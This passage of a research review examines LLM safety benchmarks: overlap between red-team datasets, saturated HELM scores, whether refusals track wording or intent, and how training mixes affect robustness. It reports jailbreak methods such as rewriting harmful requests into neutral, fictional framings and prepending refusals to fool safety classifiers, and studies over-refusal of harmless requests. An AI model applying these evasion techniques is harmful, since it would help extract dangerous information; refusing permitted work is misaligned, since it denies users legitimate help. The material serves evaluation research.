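### Several datasets, one group of authors

Good results on three datasets are weaker evidence of safety if the datasets share prompts. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) lists BeaverTails and Anthropic's red-team set as separate safety tests, and its training data includes 42,537 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Much of its training and test material therefore comes from one group of crowdworkers. The paper also tests on HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, and on jailbreak prompts collected online, which give more independent evidence. *Granite Guardian* reports separate results on BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, although it explains how they are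 related. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) also uses both of those datasets, along with a third that draws prompts from Anthropic's preference data.

BeaverTails adds new replies and new judges to questions written by Anthropic's workers. This makes it fairly independent evidence about what people consider a harmful answer, but much weaker independent evidence about what people ask, because 300,000 new labels don't add any tactics the workers never thought of.

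Some classifiers also share origins. According to *GuardReasoner* (2025), Nvidia's first Aegis Guard models started from Llama Guard, and the BeaverDam classifier was trained on BeaverTails. A researcher who uses Llama Guard, Aegis Guard and BeaverDam to judge the same replies is therefore not getting fully independent judgments. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used Llama Guard to choose which in-the-wild prompts to keep, so Anthropic's crowdworkers may have slightly influenced which attacks were kept, even among those least like their own.

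Bianchi and colleagues' study uses the same workforce's output in three places. The workforce's questions trained the model under study, its success ratings trained the model that scored harmfulness, and 100 questions from Anthropic's related preference data formed one of the tests. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that the training questions overlap with those behind the scoring model, but argue that this shouldn't matter because the test sets come from a different distribution. That argument is hard to accept for the 100 Anthropic questions. Exact repeats are probably few, since a random 2,000 of the 38,961 attacks would include only about five of any given 100. The larger concern is that the training and test questions may share the same people's phrasing and favourite topics. The study's main result doesn't depend on that test, however, because the researchers also used prompts from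 other sources and a second automatic judge.

Random splits can make training and test data even more similar. Inan and colleagues randomly assigned three-quarters of their examples to training Llama Guard and one-quarter to testing it. If 100 of the prompts came from one worker's template, about 75 would go into the training set and 25 into the test set, and the classifier could get those 25 right by recognising the template. Splitting by contributor would prevent this. The researchers also tested Llama Guard on two outside datasets, and those results are better evidence that it works on unfamiliar prompts.

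BeaverTails carries a similar risk because each question has several replies, so anyone who splits the data example by example can train and test on the same question. *CHASE* (2026), which trains and tests on BeaverTails, filtered the dataset's smaller version down to about 14,000 examples. The smaller version has only 7,774 different prompts, so many must appear more than once among the 14,000.

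Text matching cannot detect some kinds of reuse. *SSP-Bench* (2026) gives a language model prompts from existing red-team collections and has it write new ones covering the same or related harms. The instructions forbid copying, role-play and hypothetical framing, and limit each prompt to three sentences, which removes most of the source prompts' tactics. A search for duplicates would not flag the new prompts, but they could still inherit the source's choice of topics.

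Later descriptions also make the prompts sound like a much more demanding test than they are. Ji and colleagues call the questions "meticulously crafted" and credit them to Ganguli and colleagues, while Kaiyom and colleagues say that domain experts built the benchmark, partly with automated methods. But crowdworkers wrote the attacks, some by filling in a template, and *CHASE* found that a significant portion of the unsafe prompts in BeaverTails were statements or opinions instead of requests.

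### A bank of 995 items

The HELM version of Anthropic's attacks is now a fixed set of 995 items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, a catalogue entry based on HELM's leaderboard, records how 81 models answered them and lists the test as saturated. Roughly, this means that models' scores have become too close together for the test to distinguish them well. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed working definition of saturation.

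If the 995 items are a random sample of the 38,961 attacks, about 800 of them came from the 50 most prolific workers.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores for six models as of November 2025. A score of 1 is the safest possible.

| Model | Anthropic's prompts | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
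| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The six models' scores on Anthropic's prompts fall within 0.04 of each other. On HarmBench, their scores span a range of 0.58, and the model with a perfect score on Anthropic's prompts scores 0.65. HELM gives the models HarmBench's requests without jailbreaks, so the difference must lie mostly in the requests themselves or in how the judges score the replies.

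The scores are better evidence of this difference than the "saturated" label, because the lab also applies that label to *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest*, three of the other tests in HELM Safety.

Several factors could explain the high scores on Anthropic's prompts. Models have improved since 2022, and developers may have trained them on these prompts, which have been public for four years. Some of the prompts may also be easy, since the workers rated most of their own attacks as failures even against the assistants of the time. And if the prompts resemble the opening messages used for Llama Guard, around half may not call for a refusal, so a model could score well on those just by answering.

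Results also depend on how replies are judged. HELM averages graded scores from two language models. The *Anthropic Red Team* test in the aiXamine suite uses prompts from the same source, but GPT-4o grades the replies. The test counts any reply with less than a perfect grade as unsafe, including harmless replies with slightly toxic content. The two suites' scores therefore aren't directly comparable.

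### Replaying an attack

A live attacker reacts to the model. After a refusal, the pub-quiz cheat from earlier would rephrase her question, perhaps claim to be the quizmaster, and keep going for several messages. A replay sends a new model the words she wrote for an old one. If the new model refuses, the test records a success for the model and moves on to the next item. Including more of the conversation doesn't fully solve this, because her later messages respond to things the new model never said.

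Replaying these prompts measures whether a model resists attacks that people aimed at a different model, often the weakly defended prompted assistant. Attacks that beat a weak model may be useless against a strong one, as the 2026 agent competition showed.

In Anthropic's own research, static evaluations and live attacks have given different results. The company's earlier work used static evaluations, which put the same fixed questions to every model, and concluded that a prompt asking for good behaviour was an effective safety measure. Ganguli and colleagues note that this conclusion is inconsistent with the results of their live attacks, in which the prompt gave no significant protection.

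Adding fixed attacks to a fixed test can lower models' safety scores. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models HarmBench's requests in plain form and then with machine-written additions designed to get past refusals. Scores were 25.9% lower on average with the additions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.633 to 0.281, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 0.981 to 0.879. The additions were not tailored to each model, so a persistent attacker might have done better.

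### Near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

Prompts within a single list can also repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter (2026) checked for such repetition in *Intent Laundering*, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and the 200 standard requests from HarmBench. They compared the embeddings of every pair of requests within each list and counted a request as unique if its similarity to every other request was below a chosen threshold. As a baseline, they did the same with random samples of equal size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

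At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests are near-identical to another request in the dataset, and at 0.99, over 11% are almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of the requests are unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. When the researchers kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, 207 of the 520 requests remained.

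HarmBench has far fewer near-duplicates than AdvBench. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% of its requests have a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of the matching mathematics sample, and at 0.9 the researchers removed none of the 200 requests. Heavy duplication is therefore a strong criticism of AdvBench but a fairly weak one of HarmBench.

The mathematics baseline helps because a similarity of 0.85 means little without a comparison, but it is an imperfect match. Short commands that begin alike and concern crime may get similar embeddings even when the requests differ, whereas mathematics problems vary in their stories and numbers. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to reduce the effect of shared openings. They work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in showing that existing datasets are poor, but both lists are public, so anyone can repeat the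 comparison.

Duplicates can raise or lower a model's score. In a hypothetical test with 20 items, ten are versions of one request, for ways to cheat at a pub quiz without getting caught, and the other ten are all different. If a model refuses every version of the quiz request and four of the other ten, its score is 14 out of 20, or 70%. If each distinct request is counted once, its score is five out of 11, or 45%. If the model had helped with the quiz request every time, the duplicates would have lowered its score to 20%, compared with a fairer figure of 36%.

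Duplicates inflate a safety score only when models tend to refuse the repeated request. That is likely in AdvBench. Even after Golchin and Wetter removed the duplicates, the ten models they tested complied with an average of only 3.86% of the requests. (The same paper reports that models comply far more often once the alarming words are gone.) With refusal rates this high, duplicates can't raise the overall score by much. They mainly make the result look better supported than it is, since 520 refusals sound like more evidence than 207. In studies that use a small sample of AdvBench, one group of near-copies can also fill much of the sample.

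The weaknesses of these lists can spread the same way as those of Anthropic's data. Golchin and Wetter name four benchmarks that started from AdvBench or HarmBench: StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench. More than 5,700 papers have cited these six benchmarks. StrongREJECT, however, took only 25 of its 313 requests directly from AdvBench.

### The case for a fixed test

Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety because developers were choosing their own tests. They cite a survey in which only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models. If two companies report results on different prompts, nobody can tell whose model is safer. Live red teaming makes comparison even harder, because one model may face better attackers. With a shared list, every model faces the same prompts, including any duplicates.

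An old test is also useful as a minimum standard, because a model's failure on it is informative no matter how many other models pass. The requests in SimpleSafetyTests are obviously harmful, yet Kaiyom and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and a Llama 3 model agreed to write an email persuading strangers to send money.

The argument is weaker for comparing good models. On the 995 items, a gap of 0.01 is about ten replies, and a few of those could come from one worker's template or one judge's quirk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the same bunching across the whole suite, where most models from 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98. It suggests that current benchmarks may be too coarse to show meaningful differences.

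Models' ranking on plain requests also doesn't always hold under attack. In Kaiyom and colleagues' HarmBench comparison, GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain requests (0.898 to 0.849) but lower with the machine-written additions (0.602 to 0.765).

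## Does a model trained to refuse respond to harmful intent or to wording?

Refusal training shows a model which prompts to decline, but not which feature of a prompt calls for the refusal. The surface-cue hypothesis is that if a surface cue appears in nearly all the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones, the model can lower its training loss by refusing whenever the cue appears.

Suppose half the training prompts are harmful, and the word "cheat" appears in 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. A model that gives every prompt a 50% chance of needing a refusal has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that looks only for the word can do much better, because 95% of the prompts with the word are harmful and 95% of those without it are not:

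average loss = −0.95 × ln 0.95 − 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

The word alone removes about 71% of the loss. If it appeared in 99% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the others, it would remove 92%. Only the exceptions give the model a reason to learn anything more, and a uniform dataset has few of them. With no exceptions, refusing on the word and refusing on harm fit the data equally well. The model may still learn the better rule, especially if pretraining has already taught it a lot about harm, but the data doesn't force it to. (The sum treats refusal as one yes-or-no decision, whereas the real loss covers every word of the reply.)

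A model that relies on a cue in the wording, such as the word "cheat", will probably comply with harmful requests that lack the cue and refuse harmless ones that contain it. For example, it would help someone cheat at a pub quiz if she described her plan without using that word, but it would refuse a quizmaster who asked how to stop people cheating.

Neither failure proves the hypothesis. Alarming words are evidence of harmful intent, so a model that responded to intent would also refuse more often when a prompt contained them. A model that relies on wording cues might have learned them from a source other than red-team data.

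*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "mismatched generalisation" for cases where a model can understand a kind of input, such as encoded text, that its safety training never covered. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that models often answered harmful requests phrased as questions about the past. Such questions can keep all the alarming nouns, so refusals may also depend on grammatical form.

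### Taking out the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter looked for cases where models fail to refuse harmful requests that lack cues such as "without getting caught". Such phrases are among the most common in AdvBench and HarmBench, but they argue that real attackers would rarely incriminate themselves this way. They offer no data on how real attackers write, and neither does Anthropic's study of banned accounts.

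The researchers had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request, guided by eight handwritten examples. The rewrites replaced alarming language with neutral or descriptive wording and moved the request to an invented setting, such as a game world, while aiming to keep its purpose and details. GPT-5.1 also judged the replies. An original request counted as a successful attack if the reply was unsafe, but a rewritten one succeeded only if the reply was also usable in the real world.

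| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Mean of all ten models | 3.86% | 87.54% | 10.55% | 79.10% |

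The mean ASR also rose, from 3.54% to 88.06%, on 288 requests from StrongREJECT, which the researchers had not used to design the method. When they let GPT-5.1 revise its failed attempts over several rounds, every model's ASR reached at least 90%. Those later figures reflect repeated attempts as well as wording, so the first round is the better test of the hypothesis.

### Is a rewritten request still the same request?

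The experiment changed the wording and the setting together. A fictional setting is itself an attack tactic, and it belonged to the family of tactics most popular among the students who attacked Minerva-7B. The researchers never tested the requests with new wording in the original setting, or with the original wording in a fictional setting, so the results don't show how much of the rise came from removing the cues.

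The fictional setting also makes the intent harder to read. A rewritten pub-quiz request might ask how a wizard gets secret help in a riddle contest, which either a cheat or a novelist could send. The judge graded each response against the request's original harmful aim, which another model had written out, but the model under attack received only the story. Some of its "failures" may therefore be reasonable responses to an ambiguous request.

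But usable instructions are dangerous no matter who asked for them, and the judge rated at least 98% of the unsafe replies, on average, as practical in the real world. So the experiment is good evidence that rewriting can get harmful information out of these models, but weaker evidence that they respond to wording instead of intent. The rewriting may have removed many of the signs of intent along with the alarming words.

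The judge appears reliable enough to support the large rise. On 100 sampled replies, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. The paper compares the 90% favourably with the 82% agreement between pairs of experts, but a majority vote is less noisy than one person's opinion. With three experts and two labels, 82% pairwise agreement means all three agreed on about 73 of the 100 replies. The average expert therefore agreed with the majority about 91% of the time (counting their own vote), so the judge did about as well as one expert.

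High agreement is also easier to reach when most replies fall into one class, as they did here. If the experts had called 88 of the 100 replies unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would have scored 88%. Still, judging errors can't explain most of the rise. The 95% confidence interval for agreement on safety has a lower bound of 83%. Even if the other 17% of judgments were all wrong in the attacker's favour, the mean ASR would be roughly 70% on AdvBench and 62% on HarmBench. A mistake that the judge and the experts shared, such as too readily treating a fictional answer as real help, would not show up in this check.

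Golchin and Wetter work for a data-labelling company, so they have a commercial interest in this result. That is a reason to examine their interpretation closely, but not to dismiss the success rates, since other researchers can repeat the work using the instructions printed in the paper. They conclude that refusals are "largely driven by the presence of triggering cues", although they never tested the cues on their own. They also infer that companies' private safety training relies on similar cues, because rewrites based on public datasets worked on every model. The result would have been the same if the models complied too readily with requests framed as fiction.

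### Changing a single word

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one word at a time in prompts for eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. On harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one influential word with a synonym that had no harmful associations lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

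A similar swap in harmful prompts lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points. This is clear evidence that wording matters, but the change is far smaller than the rises of 84 and 69 points in Golchin and Wetter's experiment. The gap suggests that much of their effect came from something besides vocabulary, such as the fictional setting. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differed and a single swap leaves any other alarming words in place.

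The swap was possible for only 64% of the harmful prompts. About a quarter contained a word, such as "bomb" or "self-harm", that has no synonym without harmful associations. In those prompts, the alarming word makes the request harmful, so it isn't a surface cue. Golchin and Wetter's rewrites replaced such words with descriptions and invented stand-ins, which is another reason to doubt that they changed only the wording.

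Although the edited prompts were refused less often, the harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 0.04, according to a safety classifier, so many of the extra answers were presumably harmless.

Zhang and colleagues also added unrelated words to prompts. On 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, adding an alarming word at the end raised refusal by 10 to 49 points. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the eight, ten especially influential words raised refusal of harmless prompts by 37 points compared with neutral words. Nearly all the refusals treated the added word as part of the request, so a model that refuses a recipe question ending in a slur may be misreading the question rather than merely detecting a word. The synonym swaps are better evidence that models respond to wording, because they leave the meaning roughly intact.

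Intuition poorly predicted which words reduce refusal. Words suggesting an educational or professional purpose had no clear effect, while words naming a literary style did. The eight models also differed in which words affected them most, though 60 words were in the top 1% for all of them. The words that most affected Qwen3.5-4B were mainly sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes.

### Refusing harmless requests

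Over-refusal tests check whether a model refuses harmless prompts because they contain wording associated with harm. XSTest uses handwritten prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench tests for the same thing with about 80,000 prompts and adds a separate set of harmful ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on both. The table gives OR-Bench results for five of them.

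| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers had almost no correlation (−0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, so a model can refuse harmful requests without heavy over-refusal. However, the harmful prompts in OR-Bench tend to name the harm openly, so a model could refuse them by recognising words. A low rate of unsafe answers therefore doesn't show that the model would refuse the same request if it were reworded.

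Over-refusal was lower on XSTest, at 4.22% for Llama-3-8B and 0.44% for Qwen-2.5-7B. It can be far higher on prompts chosen to be difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of Hard-1K, a subset of OR-Bench with 1,319 harmless prompts. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.80% for an older Qwen model, because the two studies used different prompts and judges.

Words for groups of people can also trigger refusals. On harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Chehbouni and colleagues found that "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team half of Anthropic's preference data than in the helpfulness half, and one would expect training on data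 with that pattern to produce this kind of error. However, Al Hasan and Biswas didn't trace any refusal to a training set.

Comparable XSTest or OR-Bench figures for the newest commercial models are hard to find, but tests in specialist subjects show large differences between models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three, with the same task but a different target in each prompt: a human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates cover all three levels of risk, so they are not over-refusal rates.

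The study uses Youden's J to measure how well a model distinguishes the levels. J is the share of risky prompts the model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts, which suggests that it refused more of the harmless ones.

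Even a high J doesn't rule out reliance on wording, because a model could score well by reacting to a label in the prompt. The level of risk depends on the target's official classification, and one of the riskiest prompts states that classification in brackets. That prompt asks for a protein that binds to a toxin, which could be used to detect or neutralise the toxin.

Some refusals don't come from the model. In the study by Weidener and colleagues, nearly all of the Claude refusals (99.8%) had the same recorded reason, and they think the refusals come more from how people access the models than from the models' weights. Companies increasingly place separate classifiers around a model, and these can be strict on purpose. Anthropic says that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless cybersecurity work "out of an abundance of caution". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports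 that the safeguards on Fable 5 sent roughly 8% of the tasks in one general benchmark to an older model. Another tester recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Users see a refusal either way, but these blocks don't show what the model learned from refusal training.

Anthropic reports mixed results for its own models. Fable 5 showed very low over-refusal on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. On cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. A model that had simply become better at recognising harm would also have over-refused less.

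### Classifiers that take a refusal as proof of safety

Safety classifiers, which label replies as harmful or harmless, show the clearest link between a gap in a dataset and a cue. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) checked the training data for two families of these classifiers. Of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, 10,651 contain a refusal, and all of those are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, the other dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

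The pattern arises because developers usually get safe replies from a model that refuses harmful requests and harmful replies from one that doesn't. Their datasets therefore rarely include replies that decline and then help anyway, but such replies do exist, and a classifier needs to catch them.

Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. They tried three refusals on each reply and counted how often at least one changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal.

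| Classifier | Training data | Changed by a refusal | Changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages are shares of all the harmful replies, including those the classifier had already missed. WildGuard-7B initially caught only 67.4%, so a refusal reversed its verdict on 56% of the replies it had caught. More complete refusals changed more verdicts. The words "I cannot" alone changed 4.6%, while a full apology and refusal changed 37.7%.

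The two classifiers based on Aegis 2.0 barely reacted to refusals. That dataset includes an added set of 5,200 machine-written safe replies, many of which explain a risk or redirect the conversation instead of simply declining. These replies may have helped by giving the classifiers other ways to recognise a safe reply, though they were not counterexamples, which would pair a refusal with harmful content.

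This comparison fits the surface-cue hypothesis well, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the classifiers differ in more than their data. The smaller classifier in a family was usually easier to fool, so size matters too. The study also concerns the labels developers assign to replies, not the habits of the people who write attacks.

The shortcut also affected Qwen3Guard, the judge used to calculate the success rates in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, though only about 6% of verdicts changed in its 8-billion-parameter version. An attack success rate from such a judge may be too low if models often decline first and then comply.

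Feng and colleagues removed most of the problem without retraining by switching off the small set of internal components most responsible for the shortcut. Across seven classifiers, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the ability to recognise real refusals hardly changed. Detecting a refusal and treating it as proof of safety therefore seem to be partly separate processes.

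### Does a model represent harm separately from refusal?

A model might recognise harm and still refuse or comply based on wording. Researchers look for this in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token. They subtract the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction, then add it to hidden states or remove it to see what it controls. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a refusal direction this way. Removing it stopped models refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

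Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a second direction that seems to represent harm. They compared the end of the user's instruction with the end of the formatting that follows it. In a summary post with the same title, they explain how they used the model's mistakes to tell the two directions apart. At the end of the instruction, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model had accepted a harmful one or refused a harmless one. At the end of the formatting, they grouped by whether the model would refuse them.

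The researchers then asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same direction makes a model refuse ordinary requests. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on how it represented harm.

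If this is right, some over-refusal happens even though the model represents the request as harmless. Refusal training would then have tied the model's refusals too loosely to its existing representation of harm. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account, because alarming words affected refusal mainly at the end of the prompt, the same region where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the refusal signal.

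But the "harm" direction might represent wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes, simple classifiers that sort harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's hidden states. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets as their training examples, but their accuracy often fell sharply on other datasets. One set of probes, whose harmful training examples all came from a single collection of forbidden questions, recognised at most 7.5% of the requests in HarmBench.

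The researchers also replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless but kept the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled most of these prompts harmful. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to 83–100%. The probes had learned the form of the request. They also reacted to vocabulary, and wrongly flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

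A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, so its failure doesn't prove that the model has no better representation of harm. Wang and colleagues also mainly read the last layer at the last token, while Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the harm signal elsewhere. Many of the harmless requests that models wrongly refused presumably contained alarming words, yet their representations at the end of the instruction still resembled those of other harmless requests. A direction that represented only vocabulary would have grouped them with the harmful ones.

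Different attacks seem to interfere with the harm and refusal signals in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) compared successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, a role-play prompt, left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR, which rewrites a request until it works, suppressed the harm signal. Attacks hidden in computer code suppressed both. The harm signal was strong while the model was writing its answer to a DAN or PAIR attack. Under PAIR, the model therefore appeared to detect the harm only after it had begun to comply.

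PAIR's effect could mean that rewriting prevents the model from detecting the harm, or only that it removes the words the harm direction tracks. The second explanation is plausible because Chua and colleagues calculated that direction from 300 prompts in AdvBench, which Golchin and Wetter criticise for its loaded wording. However, when Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model to activate the harm and refusal signals together, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.7 and over-refusal dropped below its original level. If the harm signal tracked only alarming words, tying refusal to it should have increased over-refusal.

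Strengthening refusal alone is less selective. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions increased refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, and that at high strengths the two were refused at similar rates.

### Did red-team data teach the cue?

A model can rely on wording for reasons unrelated to red-team data. Ordinary text links slurs and weapons with harm, so a model may learn the association during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues state that their experiments do not show that safety training created the sensitivity they measured. They suggest repeating the measurements at successive points during safety training to see when the sensitivity appears.

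Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family behaved alike across sizes and generations, which they attribute more to the developers' safety training than to the models' architecture. But models in a family may also share pretraining data, so similarity within a family isn't enough to distinguish the effect of safety training from that of pretraining data.

The probes give cleaner evidence that training can pass on a dataset's quirks. The underlying language model stayed fixed, so the training examples determined which of its features the probes used. Word-counting classifiers with no access to the hidden states did nearly as well on the same datasets, usually with more than 95% accuracy, so wording alone was enough to sort most of the prompts. But refusal training changes far more of a model and usually uses more varied data, so a chat model won't necessarily learn the same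 shortcuts.

A cue learned from red-team data might not result from the concentration of contributors. Nearly everyone who asks about bombs uses the word "bomb", so a model could learn that cue as well from a thousand contributors as from fifty. A few prolific contributors matter more when the cue is their own habit. The template in Anthropic's dataset that asks for insults starting with a given letter is a good candidate. If a model had learned to react to that template, it should be unusually reluctant to answer harmless requests with the same form, such as a request for compliments starting with a given letter. None of these studies tested for such a cue. The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the template attacks and compare how often they refuse the requests for compliments.

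## Does a wider range of training attacks make a model more robust?

If refusal training on a few kinds of attack teaches a model to recognise only those kinds, training on more kinds should help. A clean test would train copies of one model on equal numbers of attacks, varying only the number of tactics or contributors behind them, and then evaluate each copy on attacks unlike any in its training data. Several experiments meet some of these conditions.

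### One model, six training mixes

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* used the tactics it mined from chat logs to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts with replies. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests in 13 risk categories and 50,050 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Language models then disguised requests of both kinds, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each harmful one. This produced 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 disguised harmless ones. A disguised harmless request might use an elaborate role-play to ask how quizmasters catch cheats.

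The researchers started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and fine-tuned copies of it on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed. Most copies also received some safety data. The "older public data" in the table combines Anthropic's preference data, Safe-RLHF, and DAN prompts collected online. The full mix contains 50,000 examples of each of the four WildJailbreak types.

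| Safety data added | ASR, direct requests (HarmBench) | ASR, DAN prompts | ASR, disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
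| Full mix | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The model learned to refuse the kinds of attack it had seen in training. Training on the older data, which included DAN prompts, gave good protection against DAN prompts but almost none against the other disguised requests. Training on direct requests nearly eliminated harmful replies to them but left the attack success rate on disguised requests at 57.5%.

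Training only on disguised harmful requests reduced the attack success rate on similar requests to 1.0%, but that figure alone is misleading. The model also refused more than half of the harmless requests written in the same style, and it still answered about a third of the direct harmful ones. It seems to have learned to treat an elaborate disguise as a reason to refuse.

Adding disguised harmless requests fixed most of the over-refusal and also cut the ASR on DAN prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though harmless examples contain no refusals to copy. The surface-cue hypothesis could explain this drop. When every disguised prompt in training is harmful, the model can rely on the style of the disguise, which works less well on DAN prompts because their style is somewhat different. When half of the disguised prompts are harmless, style no longer separates them from the harmful ones, so the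 model has to use something closer to the harm itself. Harmless examples had the same effect when training included both direct and disguised harmful requests. The ASR on DAN prompts was 36.7% without them and 14.0% with the full mix.

This is only one interpretation of a few training runs, and the mixes with harmless examples were presumably larger. But it suggests that harmless counterexamples can matter as much as additional kinds of attack.

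### What else differed between the mixes

The contrast between the older data and WildJailbreak is weak evidence about variety, because the quality of the replies also differed. Adding the older data raised the attack success rate on direct requests from 59.1% to 66.0%. A lack of variety might explain why safety data fails to help, but not why it makes a model worse. The researchers suspect that the replies caused the increase. Two of the older datasets consist of preference pairs, and fine-tuning on the "chosen" reply teaches the model to reproduce it even when both replies were bad and it was only the better one. By contrast, GPT-3.5 wrote detailed refusals for WildJailbreak specifically for training.

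The general training data had a similar fault. It originally included replies that began with a refusal and then complied, so the researchers removed every example containing one.

Dataset size also makes it hard to isolate the effect of variety. In the study, mixing 2,000 WildJailbreak examples with 150,000 general ones made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 WildJailbreak examples to push a combined score for safety and helpfulness above 95%. A larger sample also contains more distinct tactics, so the improvement could come from either size or variety. The researchers didn't train a model on the same number of attacks built from fewer tactics, which would have separated the two effects.

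The test attacks also favoured WildJailbreak. The 2,000 disguised harmful test requests came from the same process as the training requests, so the 1.7% measures how well the model handled new examples of familiar tactics. DAN prompts are a better test of unfamiliar tactics, and on those the model trained on the full mix had an ASR of 14.0%. Even DAN wasn't entirely new, since users had pasted it thousands of times into one of the logs that supplied the tactics.

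### Choosing a few varied attacks

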